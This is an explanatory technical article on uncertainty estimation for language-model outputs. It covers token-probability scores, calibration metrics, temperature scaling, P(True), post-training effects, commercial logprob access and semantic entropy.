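# Uncertainty estimation for language-model outputs: token probabilities, feature distances and stated confidence compared

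## What an uncertainty score measures and how it is tested

Uncertainty estimation, also called uncertainty quantification, assesses how far to trust a machine-learning model's output. Its methods give each output an uncertainty score, a number that is higher when the output deserves less trust. These scores are useful for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because the models sometimes produce false statements, called hallucinations, that read as fluently as true ones. A good score helps a person or a program decide which answers to accept and which to check.

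Researchers compute these scores from the probabilities a model assigns to its words, the distance of its internal features from familiar data, or the confidence it states when asked. Some scores are confidences, which estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that an output is correct. A feature distance has no fixed scale, so a value of 40 may be large for one model and small for another, and nobody can tell from the number alone how often answers at that distance are wrong.

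### Where the signals come from

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds an update. The vector for a given token at a given layer is its hidden state (the literature also says feature or embedding). From the final hidden state at the last position, a matrix computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax rescales these numbers into probabilities that sum to 1. This is the token distribution. A decoding rule then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The program appends that token to the text and the loop repeats until the model produces an end marker. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty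 Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, set out the same loop in notation. For a prompt x and an output y of n tokens, the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Uncertainty can thus be measured at three stages, from the hidden states, the token distribution or the finished text. Feature-distance methods use the hidden states, as do probes, small models that learn to predict correctness from them. Probability methods use the token distribution. Other methods need only the finished text and either ask the model how confident it is or compare several answers to the same prompt. Each stage follows from the one before it and loses some information. For example, the word "Paris" looks the same in the finished text whether its probability was 0.99 or 0.4. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli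 and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks the stages by the information they hold.

### Wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

People use uncertainty scores to answer two questions, whether an answer is wrong and whether an input is unlike the reference data (the data used to fit the model or the detector). Researchers call an input from a different source out-of-distribution (OOD), and describe it as "near" if it resembles the reference data and "far" if it is plainly different.

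A model can give a wrong answer to a familiar question. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks a chatbot for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica. The chatbot gave a definite answer that failed a fact-check, and when the user asked how confident it was, it replied "100% confident". A detector of unfamiliar inputs that used a collection of trivia as its reference data would be working properly if it did not flag this question, because the question is ordinary trivia.

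An unfamiliar question can also get a right answer. Suppose a detector's reference data consist of newspaper articles, and someone types "wots the capital of france". The input is unlike anything in the articles, but almost any current model will answer Paris. A flag from the detector would correctly indicate that the input came from a different source, but it would wrongly suggest that the answer was unreliable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the equivalent in image recognition, where switching from handwritten to typed characters, or from photographs to cartoons, changes how an input looks but not its correct label.

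Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores do not directly measure unfamiliarity either. Suppose an image classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs is shown an airplane. One common score is the maximum softmax probability, the probability the classifier gives its top class. It reflects uncertainty between cat and dog, which may be low if the airplane happens to share whatever features separate the two animals. A blurred photograph of a cat may produce high uncertainty, even though cats are familiar. Measuring how far the airplane's features lie from those of the training images does not reliably help, because training did not require the network to represent what makes an airplane different. The experiments behind this argument use images, and a language model's training text covers far more than two categories. But uncertainty about which label applies is logically distinct from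 unfamiliarity with the input, even when the training set is large.

Most published tests check whether a score identifies wrong answers. Liang and colleagues surveyed 159 papers and found that 146 evaluate their scores against correctness. Only three evaluate against what they call underspecification, which includes unanswerable questions, ambiguous questions and unfamiliar inputs. So a paper reporting that a method "detects uncertainty" has usually shown that the method finds errors on a question-answering benchmark, and evidence about unfamiliar inputs has to come from elsewhere.

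Even when uncertainty scores are used to find errors, they measure correctness only loosely. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most current methods measure whether a model's outputs agree with one another, not whether they are correct. If a chatbot gave the same false Antarctic temperature in all twenty samples, a score based on agreement would rate the answer as reliable.

### Ambiguity, noise and missing knowledge

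Statisticians and engineers have long divided uncertainty by its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in what is being predicted, and remains however good the model becomes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more data or a better model can supply. Shorinwa and colleagues give tomorrow's temperature as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, since no amount of training text can settle it. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is an error by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which gave 6 as the seventh decimal digit of √2. The correct digit is 5 (6 is the eighth), and suitable training data would remove the error.

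The division matters because only missing knowledge is a reason to distrust the model. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, make it exact. Let q be the true distribution over answers, with different wordings of the same answer counted as one, and let p be the model's distribution over the same answers. Then

CE(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The left side is the cross-entropy, or total uncertainty. H(q), the aleatoric part, is the entropy of the true distribution and measures how spread out the correct answers are. The last term, the epistemic part, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution departs from the true one. For example, if a user asks which hormone is lacking in type 1 diabetes, the only correct answer is insulin. H(q) is then zero and the epistemic part reduces to −log p(insulin), so any probability the model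 gives to other hormones increases its epistemic uncertainty. If the user asks which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all acceptable answers, and a model that spreads its probability over them may match the true distribution exactly.

Nobody can tell the two situations apart from p alone. Take any p over K possible answers. If the true distribution equals p, the divergence is zero. If the true distribution instead puts all its probability on the answer least likely under p, p assigns that answer a probability of at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least log K. The same p is compatible with both cases, so no formula applied to p can recover the epistemic part. Tomov and colleagues also built question sets for which they estimated q from how often facts occur together in text. For example, when asked for one component of the fire triangle,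 a perfect model would give heat, fuel and oxygen probabilities of roughly 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. On such questions, the existing methods performed close to random.

That argument keeps the division and shows that current scores cannot recover it. Others doubt the division itself, at least for language models. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that its definitions conflict even in toy cases. Suppose a learner has narrowed a yes-or-no outcome down to two hypotheses, "certainly yes" and "certainly no". Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the plausible hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means the number of hypotheses remaining. If the term means distance from the training data, the example does not contain enough information to determine it. This third definition is very close to asking whether an input is unfamiliar,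 which may explain why papers so often conflate that question with whether an answer is wrong.

Experiments have not clearly separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The aleatoric estimates detected out-of-distribution inputs about as well as the epistemic ones did.

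The answer to "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" depends on the country. This uncertainty is irreducible for a system that must reply at once, but a chatbot can remove it by asking which country the user means. Researchers therefore classify ambiguous prompts differently. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats them as inherently aleatoric on the ground that even a perfect model could not resolve them. However, it also finds the two categories insufficient and adds a scheme that separates uncertainty in the input, the reasoning, the parameters and the prediction. Tomov and colleagues exclude ambiguity that a clarifying question would resolve.

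Experimental results also support separating these cases. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 scoring methods on 539 questions, each in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. Having several acceptable answers raised the scores. If N answers are equally good and each gets probability 1/N, the negative log-probability of any one of them is log N, so a correct reply can score the same as a guess. When a question was vague, the models consistently answered one reading of it, so their scores were lower than those for plain errors. Both versions would count as aleatoric under a broad use of the word, but they distort the score in opposite directions. A system should accept any valid answer when there are several, but ask the user what they meant when the question is vague.

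Kirchhof and colleagues allow that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" convey a rough intention, and that the distinction still helps in choosing which examples to train on, provided authors say what they mean by it. The words seem reasonable as shorthand for causes of uncertainty, but a score labelled with either one needs a definition before anyone relies on it.

### Ranking and calibration

Uncertainty has no true value to compare a score with, so testers compare the score with something they can label, usually whether each answer is right, though the labels can be wrong too. They look for two properties. Ranking is how well the score places wrong answers above right ones, regardless of its numerical values. Calibration applies only to confidences and is how closely they match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right.

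The commonest measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive case has a higher uncertainty score than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(u₊ > u₋) + ½ P(u₊ = u₋)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The positive cases are wrong answers in a test of error detection and unfamiliar inputs in a test of OOD detection, so AUROCs from different papers may measure different things. For an OOD test, Li and colleagues trained a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used a feature distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats.

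The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) also measures ranking, but in terms of what a user gains by discarding answers. Reject the outputs one by one, most uncertain first, and plot the average quality of those that remain. Do the same for random rejection and for an ideal order that removes the worst outputs first. With AUC standing for the area under each curve,

PRR = (AUC(score) − AUC(random)) / (AUC(ideal) − AUC(random))

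so random rejection has a PRR of 0 and perfect rejection a PRR of 1. Suppose there are four answers, two of them wrong, and the score orders them from most to least uncertain as wrong, right, wrong, right. After zero, one, two and three rejections, the share of correct answers among those left is 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 1, an average of 0.67. The ideal order averages 0.79 and random rejection 0.5, so the PRR is about 0.57. The AUROC is 0.75, since three of the four wrong–right pairs are in the correct order. Stopping at three rejections out of four follows *Why Don't You Know?*, which caps rejection at 75% because a system that rejects everything is no use. In that study, scores based on the probability of the whole output had an average PRR of 0.580 on questions with one right answer. This fell to 0.417 when several answers were acceptable, and to 0.438 when the test mixed single-answer questions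 with vague ones.

For calibration the standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort n answers into bins by confidence and compare, within each bin B, the share of correct answers with the average confidence:

ECE = Σ (|B| / n) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

The sum runs over all bins, and |B| is the number of answers in a bin. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, use ten bins, a common choice. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability c and the outcome o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

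Brier = (1/n) Σ (c − o)²

Lower is better for both measures. The Brier score responds to calibration and also to how decisively the confidences separate right from wrong.

A confidence score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated, or be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose four answers have confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and only the first two are right. Every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 0.975 and only half the answers are right, so with a single bin the ECE is 0.475. If all four answers instead have a confidence of 0.5, the average matches the accuracy and the ECE drops to 0, but the AUROC falls to 0.5 because every comparison is a tie.

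| Measure | Confidences 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | Confidence 0.5 for all |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 1 | 0.5 |
| PRR (higher is better) | 1 | 0 |
| ECE, one bin (lower is better) | 0.475 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.466 | 0.25 |

The overconfident numbers are better for someone who can discard half the answers, because they identify exactly which half to discard. They would badly mislead someone who needs to know the chance of error to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The uniform 0.5 column gets a better Brier score, although it contains no information about which answer to trust.

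Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Replacing 0.99 and 0.98 with 1, and 0.97 and 0.96 with 0, reduces both the ECE and the Brier score to 0 while keeping the answers in the same order. In practice, the adjustment has to be learned from labelled answers, but this is often possible. An adjustment that preserves order cannot fix a bad ranking. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Ten equal bins would put all four original confidences in the top bin and again give 0.475, whereas a boundary at 0.975 would split them into two pairs and give 0.49.

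Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, and found that good calibration did not necessarily come with good ranking of errors. High accuracy did not guarantee either one. GPT-4.1, for example, was among the more accurate models but was poorly calibrated. Of the 146 papers in the survey by Liang and colleagues that test against correctness, 81 report only ranking measures, so a method can get excellent results in those papers even if its scores should not be read as probabilities.

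### What access each method needs

The choice of method often depends more on what the model's provider makes available than on these measures. Methods that need only the output text work with any model, including one behind a commercial interface (the literature calls this black-box access). One such method is verbalised confidence, which the model states in its output as a number or in words such as "probably". Another is to compare several sampled answers, which multiplies the computation because each extra answer takes another run of the model.

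Using token probabilities requires grey-box access, which Xia and colleagues divide into two levels. Some scores need only the probability of each token the model produced. Others, such as the entropy at each step, need the complete distribution over the vocabulary. Providers may withhold both. A small test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, two OpenAI reasoning models, in *Why Don't You Know?* excludes every probability-based method because these models do not expose token probabilities.

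Reading a model's hidden states requires white-box access, which in practice means running the model from downloadable weights or working for the company that built it. A feature distance also needs a reference set of inputs treated as familiar, and a different reference set gives different distances for the same model and question. The reference set does not need labels saying which answers were right, but a probe usually has to be trained on hidden states from past answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

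## Confidence from token probabilities

The uncertainty scores that need the least computation reuse the probabilities a model computes while it writes. They require no extra training or second run, so *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classes them as computationally light. They differ in how they combine token probabilities into one number for the whole answer.

### From logits to a score for the answer

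A logit is one of the numbers that softmax rescales into probabilities. For a list of logits z, the formula is:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

The sequence probability P is the product of the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ of the n tokens the model chose, and it shrinks quickly as the sequence gets longer. A 500-token answer with a probability of 0.95 at every step has a sequence probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹². Programs therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying, and model providers return log-probabilities, or "logprobs". A logprob of −0.105 corresponds to a probability of 0.9.

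Every extra token lowers the product, so sequence probability penalises long answers. The usual remedy is to take the nth root, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, also known as the length-normalised probability. Perplexity is its reciprocal:

P^(1/n) = exp((1/n) Σ log pₜ)

Perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pₜ) = 1 / P^(1/n)

Perplexity and length-normalised probability always rank answers in the same order. In their 80-model comparison, Tao and colleagues use one minus the geometric mean of the token probabilities as their token-probability score.

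Length normalisation can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose one answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and another has twelve tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. The first answer has the higher total probability (0.68 against 0.54), but the second has the higher geometric mean probability per token (0.95 against 0.88).

| Score | Three-token answer | Twelve-token answer | More trusted answer |
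|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.684 | 0.540 | Three-token |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.881 | 0.950 | Twelve-token |
| Perplexity | 1.135 | 1.053 | Twelve-token |

Which order is better depends on whether the extra tokens affect correctness. If the longer answer is a serial number, a mistake in any token makes it wrong, so the falling product reflects a real risk. If it is a one-word answer inside a polite sentence, most of the tokens have no bearing on correctness but still lower the product.

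Some researchers use the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities, which is less sensitive to a single improbable token than the geometric mean is. For nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.90 and the geometric mean is 0.79.

Mean token entropy uses the whole token distribution at each step, including the tokens the model did not choose. Writing pₜ(v) for the probability of vocabulary token v at step t,

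Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

Mean token entropy = (1/n) Σ Hₜ

Suppose the model picks a token with a probability of 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy at that step is 0.69. If fifty other tokens share it equally, the entropy is 2.65. Both steps contribute equally to perplexity, which depends only on the probability of the chosen token.

### Why a probable answer may be wrong

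Sequence probability is the probability that the model writes one exact string, whereas a user wants the probability that the answer is right. The two differ partly because a model divides its probability among different phrasings of the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". If a model gives these strings probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, the total for Paris is 0.95, but no single string scores above 0.5. Semantic entropy, the subject of the next section, addresses this by grouping sampled answers by meaning.

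Length normalisation raises the score of long phrasings, but it can also give a high score to a sentence whose key word is uncertain, because the other words are easy to predict. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with a probability of 0.4 for "Sydney" and 0.99 for each of the other five words. The geometric mean is 0.85, more than twice the probability of the word that makes the sentence false.

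A model can also assign a high probability to an error it has learned well. Models are trained to predict text, so a mistake that people often repeat can become the most probable continuation. If "Sydney" had a probability of 0.98 in that sentence, every score described so far would rate the answer as reliable. Similarly, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) observes that a final answer can be highly probable given the reasoning before it, even when that reasoning is wrong.

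Multiple-choice questions avoid the problems of phrasing and function words, because the model can answer with one letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested this format on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the options with letter labels, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities across a wide range of tasks. This held even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, so models do not always favour a popular error when the right answer is among the options.

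That success depends on having the right answer among the options. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, because the models chose that option too rarely. Comparing listed answers is evidently easier for the models than judging whether any of them is correct.

### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues applied the same one-token approach to open questions. The model first answers in its own words. A second prompt then repeats the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. The program reads the probabilities of the two replies and rescales them to sum to 1:

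P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

If the model gives 0.6 to "True", 0.2 to "False" and the rest to other tokens, P(True) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The wording of the answer matters less here, since the question is about its content. However, the same network generates the answer and evaluates it, so an error it learned well may pass the check.

The 2022 results were encouraging but depended on the prompt. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved its judgement on short-answer tasks and, to a lesser extent, on code and mathematics. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers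 overall.

Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid ones, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to correct poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T before applying softmax:

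softmax(z/T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A T above 1 flattens the distribution and a T below 1 sharpens it. With T = 2, the three probabilities from the earlier example change from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. To choose T, a developer collects answers, marks each one right or wrong, and finds the value that makes the probabilities fit the marks best. The same formula controls randomness when a model generates text, but here it only rescales the scores of existing text.

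Temperature scaling never changes which token is most probable at a given step. With two options, it also preserves the ranking of answers to different questions by confidence. With more than two, that ranking can change, because each answer's confidence depends on all the logits.

### Whether post-training damages calibration

Developers train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which produces an instruct model. Researchers have disagreed about how post-training affects calibration.

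OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training can worsen calibration. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, GPT-4's probabilities for the answers A to D had an ECE of 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. Kadavath and colleagues had already found poor calibration in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the responses people prefer. A single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three evaluations, because the training had made the probabilities too extreme but preserved much of the information in them. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86.

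This result is unsurprising because the two kinds of training have different optima. Suppose that, on some group of questions, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the correct continuations, which is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. If training instead gives one point for each right answer, choosing A with probability p earns an expected reward of 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. A model that maximises this reward therefore always answers A, and its probability no longer shows that A is wrong 40% of the time.

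Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument about cross-entropy to answers of any length. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over the meanings of its answers exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence in those meanings would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining removes any miscalibration that is easy to correct. A correction is easy only if the model can predict, before it starts to write, how its answers will divide among meanings. Such a prediction seems plausible for a question about the capital of France but less so for a long calculation.

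To test this, they sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. Across more than 650 experiments, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Many instruct models were not, and most of those were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate example responses were better calibrated than a version further trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. So the type of post-training matters, and imitation training, which uses the same loss as pretraining, appears less harmful to calibration.

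Step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration even without post-training. Base models that reasoned through grade-school arithmetic were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 sampled answers.

Tao and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They compared base and instruct versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, on MMLU-Pro. The instruct models had lower ECE and higher AUROC across model sizes, both for token probabilities and for two measures of stated confidence.

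But these studies attach the word "confidence" to different numbers:

| Study | Quantity taken as confidence | Effect of post-training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 report | Probability of each answer letter | ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074 |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Share of 50 sampled answers with the commonest meaning | Often overconfident, especially after DPO |
| Tao and colleagues | Geometric mean of token probabilities over the whole response | Lower ECE and higher AUROC in Qwen3 |

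Tao and colleagues' prompt asked for brief reasoning, an answer and a statement of uncertainty, and the geometric mean covers all of that text. The mean therefore depends on how predictable the model's wording is as well as on which option it favours. A base model has had less training in following such a format, so its mean may fluctuate for reasons unrelated to correctness. Tao and colleagues also excluded responses that did not follow the required format, so the two versions may have been compared on different sets of questions.

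Tao and colleagues' Qwen3 result shows that the average over a whole response can become more useful after post-training. They did not measure answer probabilities, so the result does not show that post-training preserves the calibration of those probabilities. There is stronger evidence that preference and reward training make a model's distribution over answers too sharp, since the effect appears in several model families and has a clear mechanism. Anyone using an instruct model should test the quantity they intend to use.

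### Token probabilities in mathematical reasoning

When a response contains pages of reasoning, a confidence score can use the probabilities of all its tokens or only those of the final answer. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, compares these choices on mathematics problems and finds that the full reasoning gives the more reliable signal. Ma and colleagues make the same comparison and report figures for five open models on three sets of arithmetic word problems, including the grade-school set GSM8K and a harder variant, GSMHard.

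They tested single-pass scores, which reuse the probabilities from the original response, and two methods that need more computation, P(True) and Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the response fixed and runs it through the model several times, each time with a different random selection of internal units switched off. If the distribution for an answer token barely changes between runs, confidence is high. The method measures this change by subtracting the average entropy of the individual distributions from the entropy of the averaged distribution. A fixed formula then converts the difference into a number from 0 to 1. The table gives the ECE for three of the models, before any calibration.

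| Model and problem set | Accuracy | Mean over all tokens | Geometric mean over all tokens | Mean over answer tokens | P(True) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.622 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSMHard | 0.320 | 0.588 | 0.556 | 0.637 | 0.634 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
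| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.028 |

The probabilities of the answer tokens alone are nearly useless as a raw confidence score. On GSMHard, Qwen3-8B-Thinking had an accuracy of 0.810 and an ECE of 0.190. These add up to 1, which means that the model gave its final answers a probability of almost exactly 1 whether they were right or wrong, because the reasoning before them had already determined the answer.

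Taking the arithmetic mean of the probabilities of all tokens gave a lower ECE than using only the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. Ma and colleagues explain this by tracking the average probability through each response. It starts out similar in right and wrong responses, then tends to rise in the right ones and fall in the wrong ones, so small differences at many steps add up to a usable signal. The geometric mean often did better than the arithmetic mean, particularly on GSMHard, perhaps because an occasional improbable step lowers it more.

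But an ECE of 0.053 or 0.006 makes the whole-response average look better than it is. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, average confidence must be within 0.053 of accuracy, so between 0.77 and 0.88. On GSMHard, the ECE of 0.457 implies an average confidence of about 0.81 if the calibration errors were all overconfidence. Average confidence may therefore hardly have changed between the two sets, even though accuracy fell by 47 percentage points. Token probabilities tend to be high in fluent text, so they look calibrated when the model's accuracy happens to be about as high.

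Dropout had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models, but it had an advantage over the single-pass scores because Ma and colleagues chose the dropout rate separately for each model and problem set. The measurement needed about five runs to become stable, so it takes roughly five times as much computation as a single pass. For P(True), adding the true-or-false question to the end of the original response, instead of starting a new prompt, gave a similar ECE and cut the number of tokens to process by 88% on average.

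Ma and colleagues then calibrated the scores on labelled answers. The temperatures they learned for the answer tokens ranged from 1.67 to 4.48, all above 1, as expected of overconfident models. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the mean over answer tokens from 0.622 to 0.091. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as raw confidence increases, reduced it to 0.064. Fifty labelled examples were often enough for a large improvement. Harder problems needed fewer because even a small sample of them contains many confident mistakes.

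Ma and colleagues applied Platt scaling to P(True), multiplying its logit by a slope a and adding a constant b. With DeepSeek-R1-8B on GSMHard, this reduced the ECE from 0.634 to 0.065, with a = 0.065 and b = −1.29. With these values, a raw P(True) of 0.5 becomes 0.22 and one of 0.9999 becomes only 0.33. Almost every answer gets a confidence near the model's overall accuracy of 0.32, so the scores are about right on average but help little in deciding which answers to check.

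Calibration curves also transferred unreliably between datasets and models. A curve fitted to Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K lowered its ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, but one fitted on GSMHard raised its ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. Applying a curve from Qwen3-4B to Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K raised the ECE by 0.458 compared with no calibration. A developer who changes the model or the type of question should collect new labels. The study covers only problems with a checkable final number, and open-ended writing would be harder to label.

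### Which commercial models return token probabilities

Anyone who runs a model from downloadable weights can read all of its token probabilities, including those of its reasoning. Commercial providers have become more restrictive. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log-probabilities. For the rest of the family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the request for log-probabilities unless they turn reasoning off by setting reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol does not.

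The restriction on logprobs with reasoning is older than GPT-6. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote an error message from the GPT-5 series saying that reasoning models do not support logprobs. In their tests, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the probability of each chosen token. However, asking GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for two or more alternatives at each step produced server errors, so users could not even approximate token entropy at the time.

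Google introduced log probabilities (logprobs) for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud platform in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) explains that the feature returned them for the chosen token and its top alternatives. Users later lost access on newer models. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, reproduces an error saying that the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support logprobs, although the same requests had worked before. Another user, J_Kvt, got no logprobs from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash but still received them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*).

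Because of these limits, developers can't compute the average over all reasoning tokens on OpenAI's GPT-6 models, even though it was the best single-pass score in the mathematics tests. They can still approximate P(True) by asking the true-or-false question many times and counting how often the model answers "true", but each repetition requires another call to the model.

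## Entropy and agreement across sampled answers

Sampling several answers to the same question can also show how a model divides its probability among different answers, which a single output cannot. The estimate is rough, since an answer with a probability of 0.1 has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten samples. But sampling doesn't require token probabilities or a list of every possible phrasing of an answer.

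### Semantic entropy

Entropy over exact strings can be misleadingly high, because it treats different phrasings of one answer as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) therefore proposed semantic entropy, which measures how widely the sampled answers vary in meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) refined the method and tested it more widely.

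The program first samples several answers to the same question. At a sampling temperature of zero, every sample is the same, and at high temperatures the answers vary more but are less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1.

The program then tests whether pairs of answers entail each other. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The tower is in Paris" entails "The tower is in France", but the reverse does not hold, so the two sentences have different meanings. A smaller language model trained for natural language inference (NLI) classifies each pair as entailment, contradiction or neither. Its input includes the question along with each answer, because an answer such as "Paris" is not a complete statement on its own.

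Answers that entail each other in both directions form a group. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. It then adds up the probabilities of the strings s in each group c and rescales the totals to sum to 1:

P(c) ∝ Σ p(s | x), summed over the strings s in c

Semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) log P(c), summed over the groups

Farquhar and colleagues also proposed a discrete version for models that do not return token probabilities. It replaces P(c) with the share of samples that fall in the group. Suppose ten samples give "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "Lyon" three times:

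| What the program counts | Shares | Entropy (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Strings: "Paris", "It's Paris", "Lyon" | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.09 |
| Meanings: Paris, Lyon | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.61 |

Grouping removes the uncertainty about wording and keeps the disagreement between the two cities. If token probabilities gave the three strings 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the totals would be 0.7 for Paris and 0.1 for Lyon. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.875 and 0.125, and the entropy falls to 0.38. The entropy estimates with and without token probabilities converge as the number of samples grows.

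### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open models from Meta, on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage. When the 30-billion-parameter model was sampled ten times per question, its answers had an average of 1.89 distinct meanings on the trivia questions it got right and 3.89 on those it got wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct meanings instead gave AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.66.

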